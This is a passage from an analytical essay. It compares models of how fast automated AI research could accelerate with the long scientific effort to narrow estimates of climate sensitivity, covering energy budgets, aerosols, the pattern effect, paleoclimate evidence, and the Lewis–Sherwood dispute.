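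The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large as in Chan and colleagues' example, r would still be 1.39, but λ − β would be 0.195 and the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months. The example may be too fast because its λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas researchers duplicating one another's work would push λ below 1. Even a narrow range for r is therefore not enough to estimate takeoff speed.

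### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Climate scientists are uncertain how much feedbacks amplify the warming, but they know that f is below 1 and that the amplification therefore ends. Their estimate of f, 0.65 ± 0.13, is almost three standard deviations below 1. *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), a blog post named after Zaliapin and Ghil's paper, gives a separate reason to rule out values above 1, which is that the climate would have been unstable to begin with.

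Two of the three 90% intervals for r that Chan and colleagues report include the threshold of 1, so it is uncertain whether fully automating AI research would make progress accelerate or fade. Steady AI progress in the past can't settle this the way a stable climate limits f, because humans did most of the research and better software did not automatically enlarge the workforce.

This means that research could improve for a long time without giving forecasters a usable upper limit on the time to takeoff, and then narrow the range quickly once the estimate is clear of the threshold. Suppose the best estimate of λ − β is 0.2, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is also 0.2, there is a 16% chance that progress never accelerates, and a 90% range for the time to a tenfold speed-up has no upper limit. Halving the standard deviation reduces that chance to 2%, and the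 range becomes 18 months to 14 years. Halving it again gives 23 months to a little over four years. An average time to takeoff means little while some of the probability is on "never", so it is clearer to report the chance of acceleration separately from the time it would take.

### What stops the growth

The research model can't hold indefinitely. With λ − β at 0.39, the infinite series of doublings would take 19 months in total, so software quality would become infinite about two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down there. They also note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

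One limit is what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long an AI system needs to produce a better successor that can start work on the next one. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before they can use it. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could improve an existing system between training runs, or make training itself more efficient, but nobody knows how much those methods would help.

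Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. If successive rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into one year. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, such as a week, only a finite number fit into any finite time, however much each one achieves. Growth may still outpace every exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If each round brings the same percentage gain, growth becomes exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter.

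Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI improvement can take. Adjusting the software tools around a model can take seconds, designing better training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains unless the slower ones also advanced. On this view, an intelligence explosion might begin with progress at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens each round, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once rounds reach their minimum length, and finally level off.

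Progress would level off because efficiency and intelligence have ceilings. Even the best possible neural network might use a computer much less efficiently than some other design would, and training data may lack information that some skills require. According to Chan and colleagues, it is uncertain how much AI can improve before such limits push r below 1. As the last column of the table shows, a tenfold speed-up requires software to become about 370 times better if λ − β is 0.39, but 10 billion times better if it is 0.1. Close to the threshold, progress could reach a ceiling long before it became ten times as fast, so the speed-up that the table puts at "five years" may never happen.

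Ceilings also make the threshold less important. Ord warns that the long-run behaviour of these models is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and that measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect them. But suppose software can improve only a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. With λ − β at 0.05, progress would end up 1.4 times as fast as at the start, and at −0.05 it would be 0.7 times as fast. These final speeds differ by a factor of two, whereas without a ceiling the equation has progress becoming infinitely fast in the first case and gradually slowing in the second. In climate, Zaliapin and Ghil's extra term similarly keeps warming finite at f = 1.

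Automated research could be fast even if λ − β is modest, because automation could speed up research before any further acceleration. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress every year. The pace of progress therefore depends not only on λ and β but also on how much faster AI researchers would be at the start and how short each round could become. Developers can time their own rounds, and Ord suggests that governments require frontier laboratories to report generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

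## What past warming could reveal

Since the late nineteenth century the planet has warmed by about 1°C. Scientists can use that warming to estimate climate sensitivity without adding up the individual feedbacks. To do so, they have to know how strongly people have disturbed the energy balance, how much warming the oceans are still delaying, and whether future warming will set off the same feedbacks as past warming.

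### From warming to sensitivity

The energy-budget method compares an early period with a recent one. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020) used four numbers to compare 1861–1880 with 2006–2018.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming between the periods | 1.03°C | 0.89 to 1.17 | Thermometers, with corrections for gaps |
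| Increase in heat uptake, mostly by the ocean | 0.6 watts per square metre | 0.3 to 0.9 | Ocean measurements for the recent period, models for the early one |
| Change in radiative forcing | 1.83 watts per square metre | −0.03 to 2.71 | Calculations from atmospheric composition |
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide | 4.0 watts per square metre | 3.5 to 4.5 | Calculations of how the gas absorbs radiation |

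Of the 1.83 watts of extra forcing, 0.6 still flow into the ocean, ice and land. The warmer planet must already be sending the other 1.23 watts back to space. It has warmed by 1.03°C, so each degree sends back about 1.2 watts. Doubled carbon dioxide adds 4.0 watts, and the planet would need to warm by about 3.3°C to send all of that back. In one line:

sensitivity = 4.0 × 1.03 / (1.83 − 0.6) ≈ 3.3°C

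Subtracting the heat uptake corrects for the time the ocean takes to warm. Without that step, the answer would be 2.3°C, which would be right only if today's forcing caused no further warming. The result is only a close proxy for climate sensitivity, because the calculation assumes that feedbacks will stay as strong as they have been so far.

Sherwood et al. then replaced the best estimates with their full ranges of error, which gave a median of 3.1°C and a 90% range of 1.9 to 14.4°C. A sensitivity of 1.5°C or less is very hard to reconcile with the record, because the planet has already warmed by about 1°C under less forcing than a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and the oceans are still warming in response. The upper limit excludes almost no value that anyone had seriously proposed.

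### Why aerosols leave the upper limit open

Most of the uncertainty in estimates of climate sensitivity from past warming comes from the forcing, and most of the uncertainty in the forcing comes from aerosols. More accurate measurements of the warming and the heat uptake would not help much. When Sherwood et al. removed nearly all the uncertainty in both, their result hardly changed.

Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide and also sulphur, which forms particles (aerosols) that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. Greenhouse warming and aerosol cooling therefore grew together for much of the industrial era, and thermometers recorded only their net effect. (Compute and software similarly improved together in the recent history of AI.) Greenhouse forcing is fairly well known, but the effect of aerosols on clouds is not. Sherwood et al. used an estimate of aerosol forcing with a 90% range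 of −3.15 to −0.37 watts per square metre.

All the other influences add up to roughly 3 watts. The next table varies only the aerosol forcing and uses the best estimates for everything else.

| Aerosol forcing (watts per square metre) | Forcing minus heat uptake | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.1°C |
| −0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6°C |
| −1.2 | 1.2 | 3.4°C |
| −1.6 | 0.8 | 5.2°C |
| −2.0 | 0.4 | 10.3°C |

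As with the feedback factor, equal steps have growing effects because the formula divides by a number approaching zero. If aerosols have cooled the planet strongly, a small net forcing produced all of the observed warming, and the climate must be very sensitive. Gregory, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *How accurately can the climate sensitivity to CO2 be estimated*, find that forcing alone introduces an error with a standard deviation of 30 to 45% of the estimate.

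Different inputs explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. In 2018 Lewis and Curry used a forcing of 2.5 watts and warming of 0.8°C, and estimated a sensitivity of 1.5°C, with a 90% range of 1.05 to 2.45°C. In 2020 Sherwood et al. used much the same formula and found a median of 3.1°C, which is above that entire range.

Researchers can try to separate the effects of aerosols and greenhouse gases by where and when they acted. Aerosols affect some regions far more than others, and since the 1980s they have followed a different course from greenhouse gases. Studies that use these differences get much lower upper limits, but they disagree. Two that Sherwood et al. compared used similar observations but reported 90% ranges of 1.2 to 3.1°C and 2.0 to 3.2°C. Sherwood et al. kept the simple energy budget because it needs the fewest assumptions, though they accepted that some of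 the strongest aerosol values in their range fit the historical record poorly. Their upper limit of 14.4°C is therefore partly a result of choosing a cautious method.

How much better knowledge of aerosols would narrow the range of climate sensitivity depends on how strong their cooling turns out to be. Watson-Parris and Smith (2022), in *Large uncertainty in future warming due to aerosol forcing*, examined 3,751 simulations that all matched the observed temperatures, ocean heat and carbon dioxide. The simulations with weak aerosol cooling had no high sensitivities, while those with strong cooling still had a wide range. The strength of the cooling matters this century because clean-air laws are removing the particles and exposing the warming they hid. In one scenario with steep emission cuts, the planet had a better than even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming if aerosol cooling was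 weak, but only about an even chance of staying below 2°C if it was strong.

### Why the location of warming matters

Climate feedback depends partly on where the ocean surface warms, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. The energy budget counts a degree of warming the same wherever it happens, so it would miss this effect even if we knew the forcing perfectly.

In the tropical Pacific, a degree of warming in the west limits further warming much more than a degree in the east. In the west, air rises from warm water high into the atmosphere and spreads extra warmth through the upper air of the tropics. This sends more heat to space and increases the low clouds that reflect sunlight. In the east, sinking air traps extra warmth near the surface, where it breaks up low clouds.

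So far the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean around Antarctica have warmed little, partly because cold water rises from the deep ocean there. Climate models, theory and evidence from ancient climates all suggest that these regions will eventually warm more than average. If they do, Earth will lose less extra heat to space for each degree of future warming than it has for each degree so far, and estimates of climate sensitivity based on past warming will be too low.

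To measure the effect, modellers gave six atmosphere models the sea temperatures that ships and satellites had recorded. The results implied a climate sensitivity of 1.6 to 2.1°C, compared with 2.4 to 4.6°C when the same models simulated a large rise in carbon dioxide. From this, Sherwood et al. estimated that each degree of warming will in the long run send 0.5 watts less back to space than it has so far, give or take 0.5. In the worked example, that reduces 1.2 watts per degree to 0.7 and raises the sensitivity from 3.3 to nearly 6°C. A reduction of a full watt would raise it to about 20°C.

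The value that best fits the observations rose less, from 2.5 to 3.8°C, because the peak of such a lopsided curve lies well below its middle. The 90% range, calculated from a uniform prior between 0 and 20°C, went from 2.0–16.1°C to 2.8–18.6°C. This made it even less useful, because an upper limit so close to 20°C comes from the prior and not from the data.

This correction assumes that the observed pattern is temporary, but the models that predict a different long-run pattern have failed to reproduce the recent one. If the recent pattern is the planet's lasting response to carbon dioxide, the unadjusted estimate is more accurate. Sherwood et al. thought this unlikely because the pattern since about 1980 resembles known natural swings in the Pacific, some of which seemed to be reversing. There is stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

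Gregory and colleagues found that the apparent sensitivity varied by a factor of two between periods. For 1985–2011 it was only 1.6°C, and they suspected that volcanic eruptions or natural variation had shaped the pattern of warming. For the 1920s to the 1950s, which had no large eruptions, atmosphere models run with observed sea temperatures gave about 2.0 to 4.5°C. The researchers suggested that the first 30 years of this century might yield a more accurate estimate, unless another major volcano erupts.

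### How long observation could take

Scientists can estimate in advance how fast new measurements will reduce the uncertainty. In the method Olson et al. describe, a researcher chooses a "true" sensitivity, runs a model with it, adds random noise to imitate measurement errors, and then tries to recover the chosen value from the artificial data.

*Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* (Urban, Holden and colleagues, 2014) used a simple energy-balance model to estimate when observations of global temperature and ocean heat uptake could distinguish between different climate sensitivities. It found that they could distinguish 1.5°C from 3°C by 2030, but that distinguishing 3°C from 4.5°C would take until 2040, and 4.5°C from 6°C until 2065. Each pair differs by 1.5°C, but higher sensitivities take longer to tell apart.

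High values are slow to show themselves because a more sensitive planet takes longer to finish warming. Imagine that carbon dioxide doubles overnight and that the ocean is a single, well-mixed layer. On the first day no warming has happened yet, so there is no feedback, and the surface warms at the same rate whatever the sensitivity. The difference appears only as the warming builds up:

warming after t years = sensitivity × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

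Here τ is the response time, which is proportional to the sensitivity. If τ is 30 years for a sensitivity of 3°C, it is 60 years for 6°C.

| Climate sensitivity | Warming after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.73°C | 1.3°C | 1.5°C |
| 3°C | 0.85°C | 1.9°C | 2.9°C |
| 4.5°C | 0.90°C | 2.2°C | 4.0°C |
| 6°C | 0.92°C | 2.4°C | 4.9°C |

After 30 years, a climate sensitivity of 3°C produces 0.6°C more warming than one of 1.5°C, but a sensitivity of 6°C produces less than 0.2°C more than one of 4.5°C. Natural variation moves the global temperature by about 0.1°C from year to year, and errors in the forcing can easily hide the rest of that smaller difference.

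Urban and colleagues assumed measurements of heat in the whole ocean, which made their dates optimistic. Using only global totals had the opposite effect, because regional data hold more information. More importantly, they used the same model to produce and interpret the artificial data, so the test leaves out structural uncertainty, including any pattern effect the model lacks.

*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) made the test harder by treating every parameter of its model as uncertain, including how much heat the deep ocean can hold. After 30 years of artificial observations, from 2020 to 2050, the 90% range for climate sensitivity was between 40% and 109% of its original width, depending on the true value. If the true value was 3°C, the range shrank by 42%. If it was about 5°C, the range was still 2.9°C wide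 in 2100 and its centre was 16% off.

They traced the problem to the deep ocean, which takes around 200 years to respond, compared with about ten for the surface layer. The slow response accounts for about 42% of the eventual warming at low sensitivity and about 56% at high sensitivity. Most of the evidence about a very sensitive climate would therefore arrive centuries from now. The transient climate response, which depends mainly on the surface layer, was much easier to learn. Its range narrowed to between 33 and 44% of its original width by 2050, whatever the true value. People planning for this century may get a usable answer long before anyone settles the value of climate sensitivity.

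### When research widens a range or misleads

More data can leave a range at 109% of its original width even when everyone reasons correctly. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013) called new knowledge that increases uncertainty "disconcerting learning" in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*. They distinguished it from "negative learning", a term that Oppenheimer and two co-authors introduced in 2008 for new information that moves beliefs away from the truth. Either can happen without the other, since a range can widen while its centre moves towards the right answer, or shrink around a wrong one.

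Curry's *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty* reproduces the paper's conclusions, which attribute disconcerting learning to evidence that is surprising but inconclusive. Suppose someone gives a sensitivity of 3°C a 90% chance and 6°C a 10% chance. The standard deviation of that belief is 0.9°C. A new result that is nine times as probable if the sensitivity is 6°C than if it is 3°C makes the odds even and raises the standard deviation to 1.5°C. A second, equally strong result gives 6°C a 90% chance and brings the standard deviation back to 0.9°C. A third reduces it to 0.3°C. If the sensitivity is in fact 6°C, every result moved the belief closer to the truth, including the first, which increased the uncertainty.

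With only two possible values, the condition is exact. Let p be the probability of the less likely value, and L the number of times more probable the evidence is if that value is true. The spread grows when

1 < L < ((1 − p)/p)²

With p at 10%, evidence widens the spread if L is between 1 and 81. Evidence with L below 1 favours what the person already believed, and evidence with L above 81 is strong enough to make the person confident of the opposite.

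The effect of new data also depends on the shape of the starting belief. If both the belief and the measurement error follow bell curves, new data always narrow the range, however surprising they are. Hannart and colleagues showed that the range can widen when the distribution is lopsided or has a heavy tail, as the one for climate sensitivity does.

Before the evidence arrives, a person should still expect it to reduce uncertainty on average. In the example, suppose the surprising result has a 45% chance of appearing if the sensitivity is 6°C and a 5% chance if it is 3°C. It will appear 9% of the time and raise the standard deviation to 1.5°C. The other 91% of the time, its absence will lower the standard deviation to 0.7°C. Hannart and colleagues concluded that the width of the range is a poor measure of scientific progress.

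With the aerosol estimate from the IPCC's 2013 report, the energy budget in Sherwood et al. gives a 90% range of about 1.7 to 5°C for climate sensitivity. A newer aerosol estimate, which covered more of the ways aerosols affect clouds and relied less on satellite-based figures, raised the upper limit to 14.4°C.

Negative learning is harder to identify, because that requires knowing the true value. Skeptical Science describes a study that used temperatures up to 2011 and found a most likely sensitivity of 2.5°C. Without the data after 2001, the most likely value was 2.8°C and the range was slightly wider. Natural cycles in the Pacific may have held down surface warming in that extra decade. If so, the additional data made the researchers more confident in a less accurate estimate. Sherwood et al. similarly concluded that energy-budget studies that had ignored the pattern effect set limits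 that were "unjustifiably tight and too low".

### The wider spread of newer climate models

Climate models also became more detailed without agreeing more closely. Those in the IPCC's 2013 report had sensitivities from 2.1 to 4.7°C, according to Gregory and colleagues. The next generation, released from about 2019, had a wider spread, with many models above 5°C. According to *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024), this is unsurprising because every component that modellers have added, from sea ice to ocean chemistry, brought its own uncertainties.

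Improved simulation of clouds was a possible reason to believe the high values, but it did not by itself show that they were right. As the air warms, ice in clouds turns to liquid water, which reflects more sunlight and so limits the warming. Some newer models start with more liquid and less ice, so they have less ice to melt and this effect is weaker. However, RealClimate (2020) pointed out that other models had also gained liquid water while their sensitivity rose only modestly.

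A wider spread among models is not quite the same as disconcerting learning, because the models are not a random sample of possible climates and their spread doesn't measure how probable each value is. Many scientists therefore used observations to separate the good models from the bad. The warming since the 1970s seemed ideal for this because global aerosol forcing changed little in that period. Models with high sensitivity tended to warm faster than observed. *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints* (Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison for 1981–2014, when the planet warmed by 0.18°C per decade, and got a sensitivity of 2.7°C with a 90% range of 1.5 to 3.9°C.

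They then showed why that range is too narrow. The models had put too much of their warming in the regions where it most amplifies further warming. In simulations with the observed pattern of sea temperatures, even highly sensitive models were consistent with the observed rate of warming. The models might have warmed too fast because they had the wrong pattern, the wrong sensitivity, or both, and the temperature record isn't enough to tell which. Armour and colleagues concluded that recent warming reveals very little about climate sensitivity and that scientists need other observations to rule out high values. The IPCC had relied partly on studies of recent warming when it lowered its upper limit in 2021, whereas the combined estimate of 2020 took its upper limit mainly from other evidence.

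## How combined evidence narrowed the climate range

Recent warming sets a firm lower limit on climate sensitivity but almost no upper limit. The range narrowed after Sherwood et al. combined the temperature record with studies of individual feedbacks and traces of ancient climates. The project had 25 authors, partly because few scientists fully understand more than one or two of these fields. They estimated a close proxy for climate sensitivity, the long-term warming extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. In climate models, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is on average about 6% higher than this proxy.

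### What the feedbacks add up to

If nothing but temperature changed, each degree of warming would send an extra 3.2 watts per square metre to space. Extra water vapour and a related change in how temperature falls with height offset 1.15 of those watts, and the loss of snow and ice offsets another 0.3, which leaves 1.75. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 4.0 watts, so the planet would warm by about 2.3°C if clouds stayed as they are.

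Clouds probably change as the climate warms. Sherwood et al. estimated six of these changes separately. In the table, a positive number means the change adds to the warming.

| Cloud response to warming | Watts held back per degree | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| High clouds rise | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Low cloud over tropical oceans shrinks | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The spreading tops of tropical storm clouds change in area | −0.20 | 0.20 |
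| Cloud over land shrinks | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Low cloud over mid-latitude oceans shrinks | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Low cloud near the poles changes in thickness | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| All clouds | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The evidence is strongest that high clouds will rise as the climate warms. Theory predicts that their tops will move up to stay at nearly the same temperature, so they will send little extra heat to space while the surface below them warms. Satellite trends, detailed simulations and every current climate model also show them rising. Low clouds over tropical oceans were harder to predict, because global models are too coarse to simulate the air motions that form them. Researchers instead simulated small patches of atmosphere on a grid of about 10 metres and used satellites to observe how cloud cover responds to sea temperature. Both methods suggested that these clouds will shrink and let in more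 sunlight. The estimate for storm-cloud tops has the largest error in the table, and Sherwood et al. thought that researchers might be underestimating the remaining uncertainty about clouds other than tropical low clouds.

With the effect of clouds included, the planet loses an extra 1.30 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. On this evidence alone, the median climate sensitivity is 3.1°C and the 66% range is 2.3 to 4.6°C. For sensitivity to be 2°C, clouds would have to increase that loss by 0.25 watts per degree, which would mean that several kinds of evidence were wrong about at least one type of cloud. For sensitivity to be 4.5°C, clouds would have to reduce it by about 0.86 watts per degree, nearly twice the best estimate.

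Adding up individual feedbacks gives the wrong total if any are missing. Sherwood et al. therefore compared their total with satellite measurements of how Earth's energy balance changes between warm and cool years, which should include every fast feedback. The best of those studies gave 1.13 to 1.25 watts per degree, close to their total of 1.30, but the check is weak. One analysis gave 1.18 for 2001–2013 and only 0.27 when it included two more years, though the errors were large enough for the results to be compatible.

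We can also use these numbers to test Roe and Baker's 2007 prediction that research on physical processes would narrow the range only slowly. In their terms, the feedback factor is 1 − 1.30/3.20, or 0.59, with an error of 0.14. The two estimates that Roe and Baker used had errors of 0.13 and 0.14, so thirteen years of work on clouds and other feedbacks had hardly reduced the error. The newer error estimate did have a better basis, because the earlier ones measured only the spread among climate models, whereas Sherwood et al. also used satellites, theory and fine-scale simulations.

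### Two ancient climates

About 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, Earth was 5°C colder than before industrialisation, give or take 1°C. Scientists infer this from proxies, which are physical or chemical traces that vary with temperature, such as those in the shells of tiny sea creatures. Air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice show that the atmosphere then held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 284 in 1850.

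Lower carbon dioxide accounts for only about 2.3 watts of the ice age's negative forcing. Sherwood et al. attributed 3.2 watts to the ice sheets and the lower sea level, 1.1 to changes in vegetation, 1.0 to dust, and nearly 0.9 to methane and nitrous oxide. The total is 8.4 watts, with a standard deviation of 2. The ice age lasted long enough for the oceans to adjust, so the simplest estimate needs no correction for heat uptake:

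sensitivity = 4.0 × 5 / 8.4 ≈ 2.4°C

Most studies suggested that the climate was somewhat less sensitive in the ice age than it is today. Allowing for that moved the best-fitting value to 2.5°C and made the estimate less certain. Even if the cooling was only 3°C, a sensitivity of 1°C would require about 8 watts of forcing from the ice sheets, at least twice the usual estimates. A sensitivity of 6°C is easier to defend, but it would require about 7°C of cooling, plus either a weak effect from ice sheets and other influences or a climate that was much less sensitive when cold.

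The Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, provides a separate estimate. Carbon dioxide was around 375 parts per million, and the planet was about 3°C warmer than before industrialisation. Because each doubling of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect, the rise from the pre-industrial level of 284 to 375 counts as 0.40 of a doubling. Methane and nitrous oxide multiply that by about 1.4, and the slow retreat of ice sheets and spread of vegetation by about 1.5, bringing the total to the equivalent of 0.84 of a doubling. Dividing 3°C by 0.84 gives 3.6°C per doubling. The full calculation, which includes the errors in every input and the adjustment to the 150-year proxy, has a best fit of about 3.2°C.

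Neither the ice-age estimate of climate sensitivity nor the Pliocene one is precise, but their errors are mostly unrelated. Researchers use different proxies for the two periods, and a mistake about ice-age dust wouldn't affect the Pliocene estimate.

### Multiplying the likelihoods

Sherwood et al. multiplied the likelihoods from the different kinds of evidence, which can exclude values that no single kind excludes.

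Take 6°C. A rough calculation from the averages and errors above shows how well it does compared with 3°C:

| Evidence | Support for 6°C relative to 3°C |
|---|---|
| Individual feedbacks | 0.36 |
| Last ice age | 0.40 |
| Pliocene | 0.36 |
| All three multiplied | 0.05 |

Any one row alone leaves 6°C as a serious possibility, but with all three combined, 6°C has about a twentieth of the support that 3°C has. The warming record adds little to the case against 6°C, because strong aerosol cooling or a large pattern effect would make that record compatible with very high values.

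At the low end, the warming record matters much more. In both the study of feedbacks and the warming record, a sensitivity of 1.9°C has about a fifth of the support of the best-fitting value. Multiplying the two fractions gives about one twenty-fifth.

The result was a median of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. Sherwood et al. then repeated the calculation with different priors and with allowances for uncertainties that are hard to quantify. In these tests, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as its 2013 range. Its 90% range was 2 to 5°C.

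When evidence is combined by multiplication, studies that disagree can also narrow the range. The IPCC gave no best estimate in 2013 because of such disagreement, but Sherwood et al. call it a misconception that differences must indicate a problem. If one study shows that the sensitivity is above 3°C and another that it is between 0 and 4°C, their ranges differ, but together they put it between 3 and 4°C. Differences are a problem only when the ranges barely overlap.

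### New evidence, new method or new trust

Sherwood and Forest attribute the narrower range partly to new evidence and partly to the new approach. The lower and upper bounds changed for different reasons.

The lower limit rose mainly because of new evidence. The IPCC's limit of 1.5°C rested on estimates from recent warming, and by 2020 researchers knew that the pattern effect had lowered those estimates. They also had better reasons to think that clouds amplify warming. The evidence on feedbacks alone now gave a lower limit of 2.3°C, and combining it with the other evidence raised the limit to 2.6°C.

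At the upper end, the feedbacks alone would have left the limit at 4.6°C, slightly above the old one, and the warming record couldn't lower it. The drop to 3.9°C therefore came almost entirely from the ancient climates. It required scientists both to trust that evidence more and to combine it with the other evidence by multiplying. Climate scientists had drawn conclusions about sensitivity from ancient climates since the 1980s, and a major assessment appeared in 2012. But according to Sherwood and Forest, many in the field didn't fully accept this work because they worried about errors in the proxies, unknown forcings and geological changes. If the IPCC had accepted it without multiplying, it would have had only one more wide range to compare with the others.

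Researchers came to trust the ice-age evidence more partly because they quantified the old doubts about it. The published errors for individual ice-age forcings combine to about 1.4 watts per square metre, but Sherwood et al. used 2 in case the forcings interact or the published errors were too small. For dust, they allowed an error as large as the estimate. A sceptic who thinks ice-age forcing is poorly known can check whether 2 watts is enough, which is more useful than arguing over whether to admit the evidence at all.

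Combining the evidence reduced the error in the feedback factor from about 0.14 to 0.08. Roe and Armour had expected this kind of progress from combining estimates.

### What happens if the evidence shares an error

Multiplying is justified only if the errors are independent. Sherwood et al. explain this with a thermometer whose readings have a typical error of 2°C. Combining its reading with one from a different kind of instrument that has the same typical error reduces the error to 1.4°C. Reading the same thermometer twice leaves the error at 2°C, because the second reading repeats the error in the first. Two thermometers from the same manufacturer would fall somewhere in between. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the combined error would be 1.7°C.

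If the ice-age and Pliocene estimates in the 6°C example had exactly the same fault, they would count as one piece of evidence, and the support for 6°C would be about 0.14 instead of 0.05. A shared error can also shift the answer without widening the range. If several estimates are all too high by the same amount, they still agree, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

Sherwood et al. took several precautions against this. They excluded aerosol estimates derived from the observed warming, because using them would have counted the temperature record twice. They also left 17 "emergent constraints" out of the main calculation. To find one, researchers look across a set of climate models for a present-day quantity that correlates with sensitivity, then measure it in the real world. The 17 central estimates of sensitivity lay between 2.8 and 4.2°C and averaged 3.6°C. They were weaker evidence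 for a value above 3°C than their agreement suggests, because they all depended on the same models and some used the same cloud observations as the study of feedbacks. Also, when researchers tested five constraints from older models on the next generation of models, four failed to predict sensitivity.

Climate models still had some role in interpreting every line of evidence, so the lines were only approximately independent. The most worrying possible shared error is the models' prediction that the eastern tropical Pacific will eventually warm more than the west. If that prediction is wrong, the correction for the pattern effect is too large, and some estimates of cloud feedback may also be too high. The simple calculations for the ice age and the Pliocene depend less on that prediction because they start from temperature changes that are already complete.

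### Lewis's lower estimate

In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, repeated Sherwood et al.'s calculation with the same basic equations but different inputs. His median estimate was 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. He put the chance of a value below 2.3°C at more than 50%, compared with 5% in Sherwood et al.

Sherwood and Forest objected that Lewis had used evidence selectively. Most importantly, they wrote, he had rejected the possibility of a large pattern effect and reduced the expected cooling from aerosols, and these two choices made it possible to conclude that the warming record rules out a high sensitivity. They said the "errors" Lewis claimed to have found were differences of opinion about methods and priors and had little effect on the outcome.

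Lewis (2025) replied in *Comment on “Opinion”* with a breakdown of where the reduction came from. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the calculation | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood et al., unchanged | 3.1°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Different prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.2°C | 2.3–5.05°C |
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and the conversion between climate sensitivity and its proxy | 2.8°C | 1.95–4.35°C |
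| Newer figures for recent warming and for forcing other than aerosols | 2.6°C | 1.85–4.1°C |
| Less cooling and more forcing in the last ice age | 2.5°C | 1.7–3.9°C |
| Newer Pliocene simulations | 2.4°C | 1.65–3.65°C |
| Weaker cloud feedback and a small change to the no-feedback response | 2.2°C | 1.55–3.3°C |
| Smaller pattern effect and weaker aerosol cooling | 2.2°C | 1.55–3.2°C |

Lewis is right about the central accusation, because the two choices that Sherwood and Forest singled out barely change the result. Lewis's estimate from the warming record alone had a 90% range of 1.2 to 7.6°C, which doesn't rule out a high sensitivity. At least one of the errors was also real. A coding mistake had made one uncertainty ten times too small in an estimate for a hot period about 56 million years ago. The online version of the 2020 assessment now corrects the mistake, and the main result didn't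 use evidence from that period.

The largest reduction comes from a dispute about how to calculate the 4.0 watts. Modellers can find the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide by holding sea temperatures fixed in a simulation and recording how the energy balance changes. They can also let the simulated planet warm for 150 years, plot the energy imbalance against the warming, and extend a straight line back to the point of no warming. In most models, each degree of warming sends more heat back to space in the first decades than later, so the points don't quite follow a straight line, and the second method gives a smaller forcing than the first.

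Sherwood et al. took the forcing from simulations with fixed sea temperatures, but they defined the feedbacks as those that act over the 150 years. Lewis argues that this mismatch inflated the estimates from feedbacks and from recent warming by about 16%. Sherwood et al. had also noticed the mismatch, but they and Lewis disagree about how much of the evidence it affects. Sherwood et al. put the error at about 15% for feedbacks taken from global climate models but below 5% overall, because they thought that satellite measurements, theory and fine-scale simulations were free of the problem. Sherwood and Forest's article doesn't discuss the mismatch, although it affects Lewis's result far more than the pattern effect does.

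Lewis's other changes are easier to question. Lewis calls most of them uncontentious, but nearly all lower the estimate. For the last ice age, Lewis chose a cooling estimate that matches one recent reconstruction, though two others showed more cooling. Lewis's reason was that only the chosen method kept the climate-model average from biasing the result. The choice matters because in the simple ice-age calculation, every extra degree of cooling adds almost 0.5°C to the sensitivity. Lewis also concedes that the cut in cloud feedback, from 0.45 to 0.27 watts per degree, is uncertain. Restoring the original value raises the median to 2.28°C, and also restoring the original aerosol and pattern-effect estimates raises it only to about 2.3°C.

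Lewis's range is narrower in degrees than that of Sherwood et al., but Lewis is less certain about how strongly the planet resists warming. Dividing 4.0 watts by the limits of each 66% range gives 1.0 to 1.5 watts per degree for Sherwood et al. and 1.5 to 2.3 for Lewis. Lewis's temperature range is still narrower because feedback magnifies errors less when the sensitivity is low.

### The choice of prior

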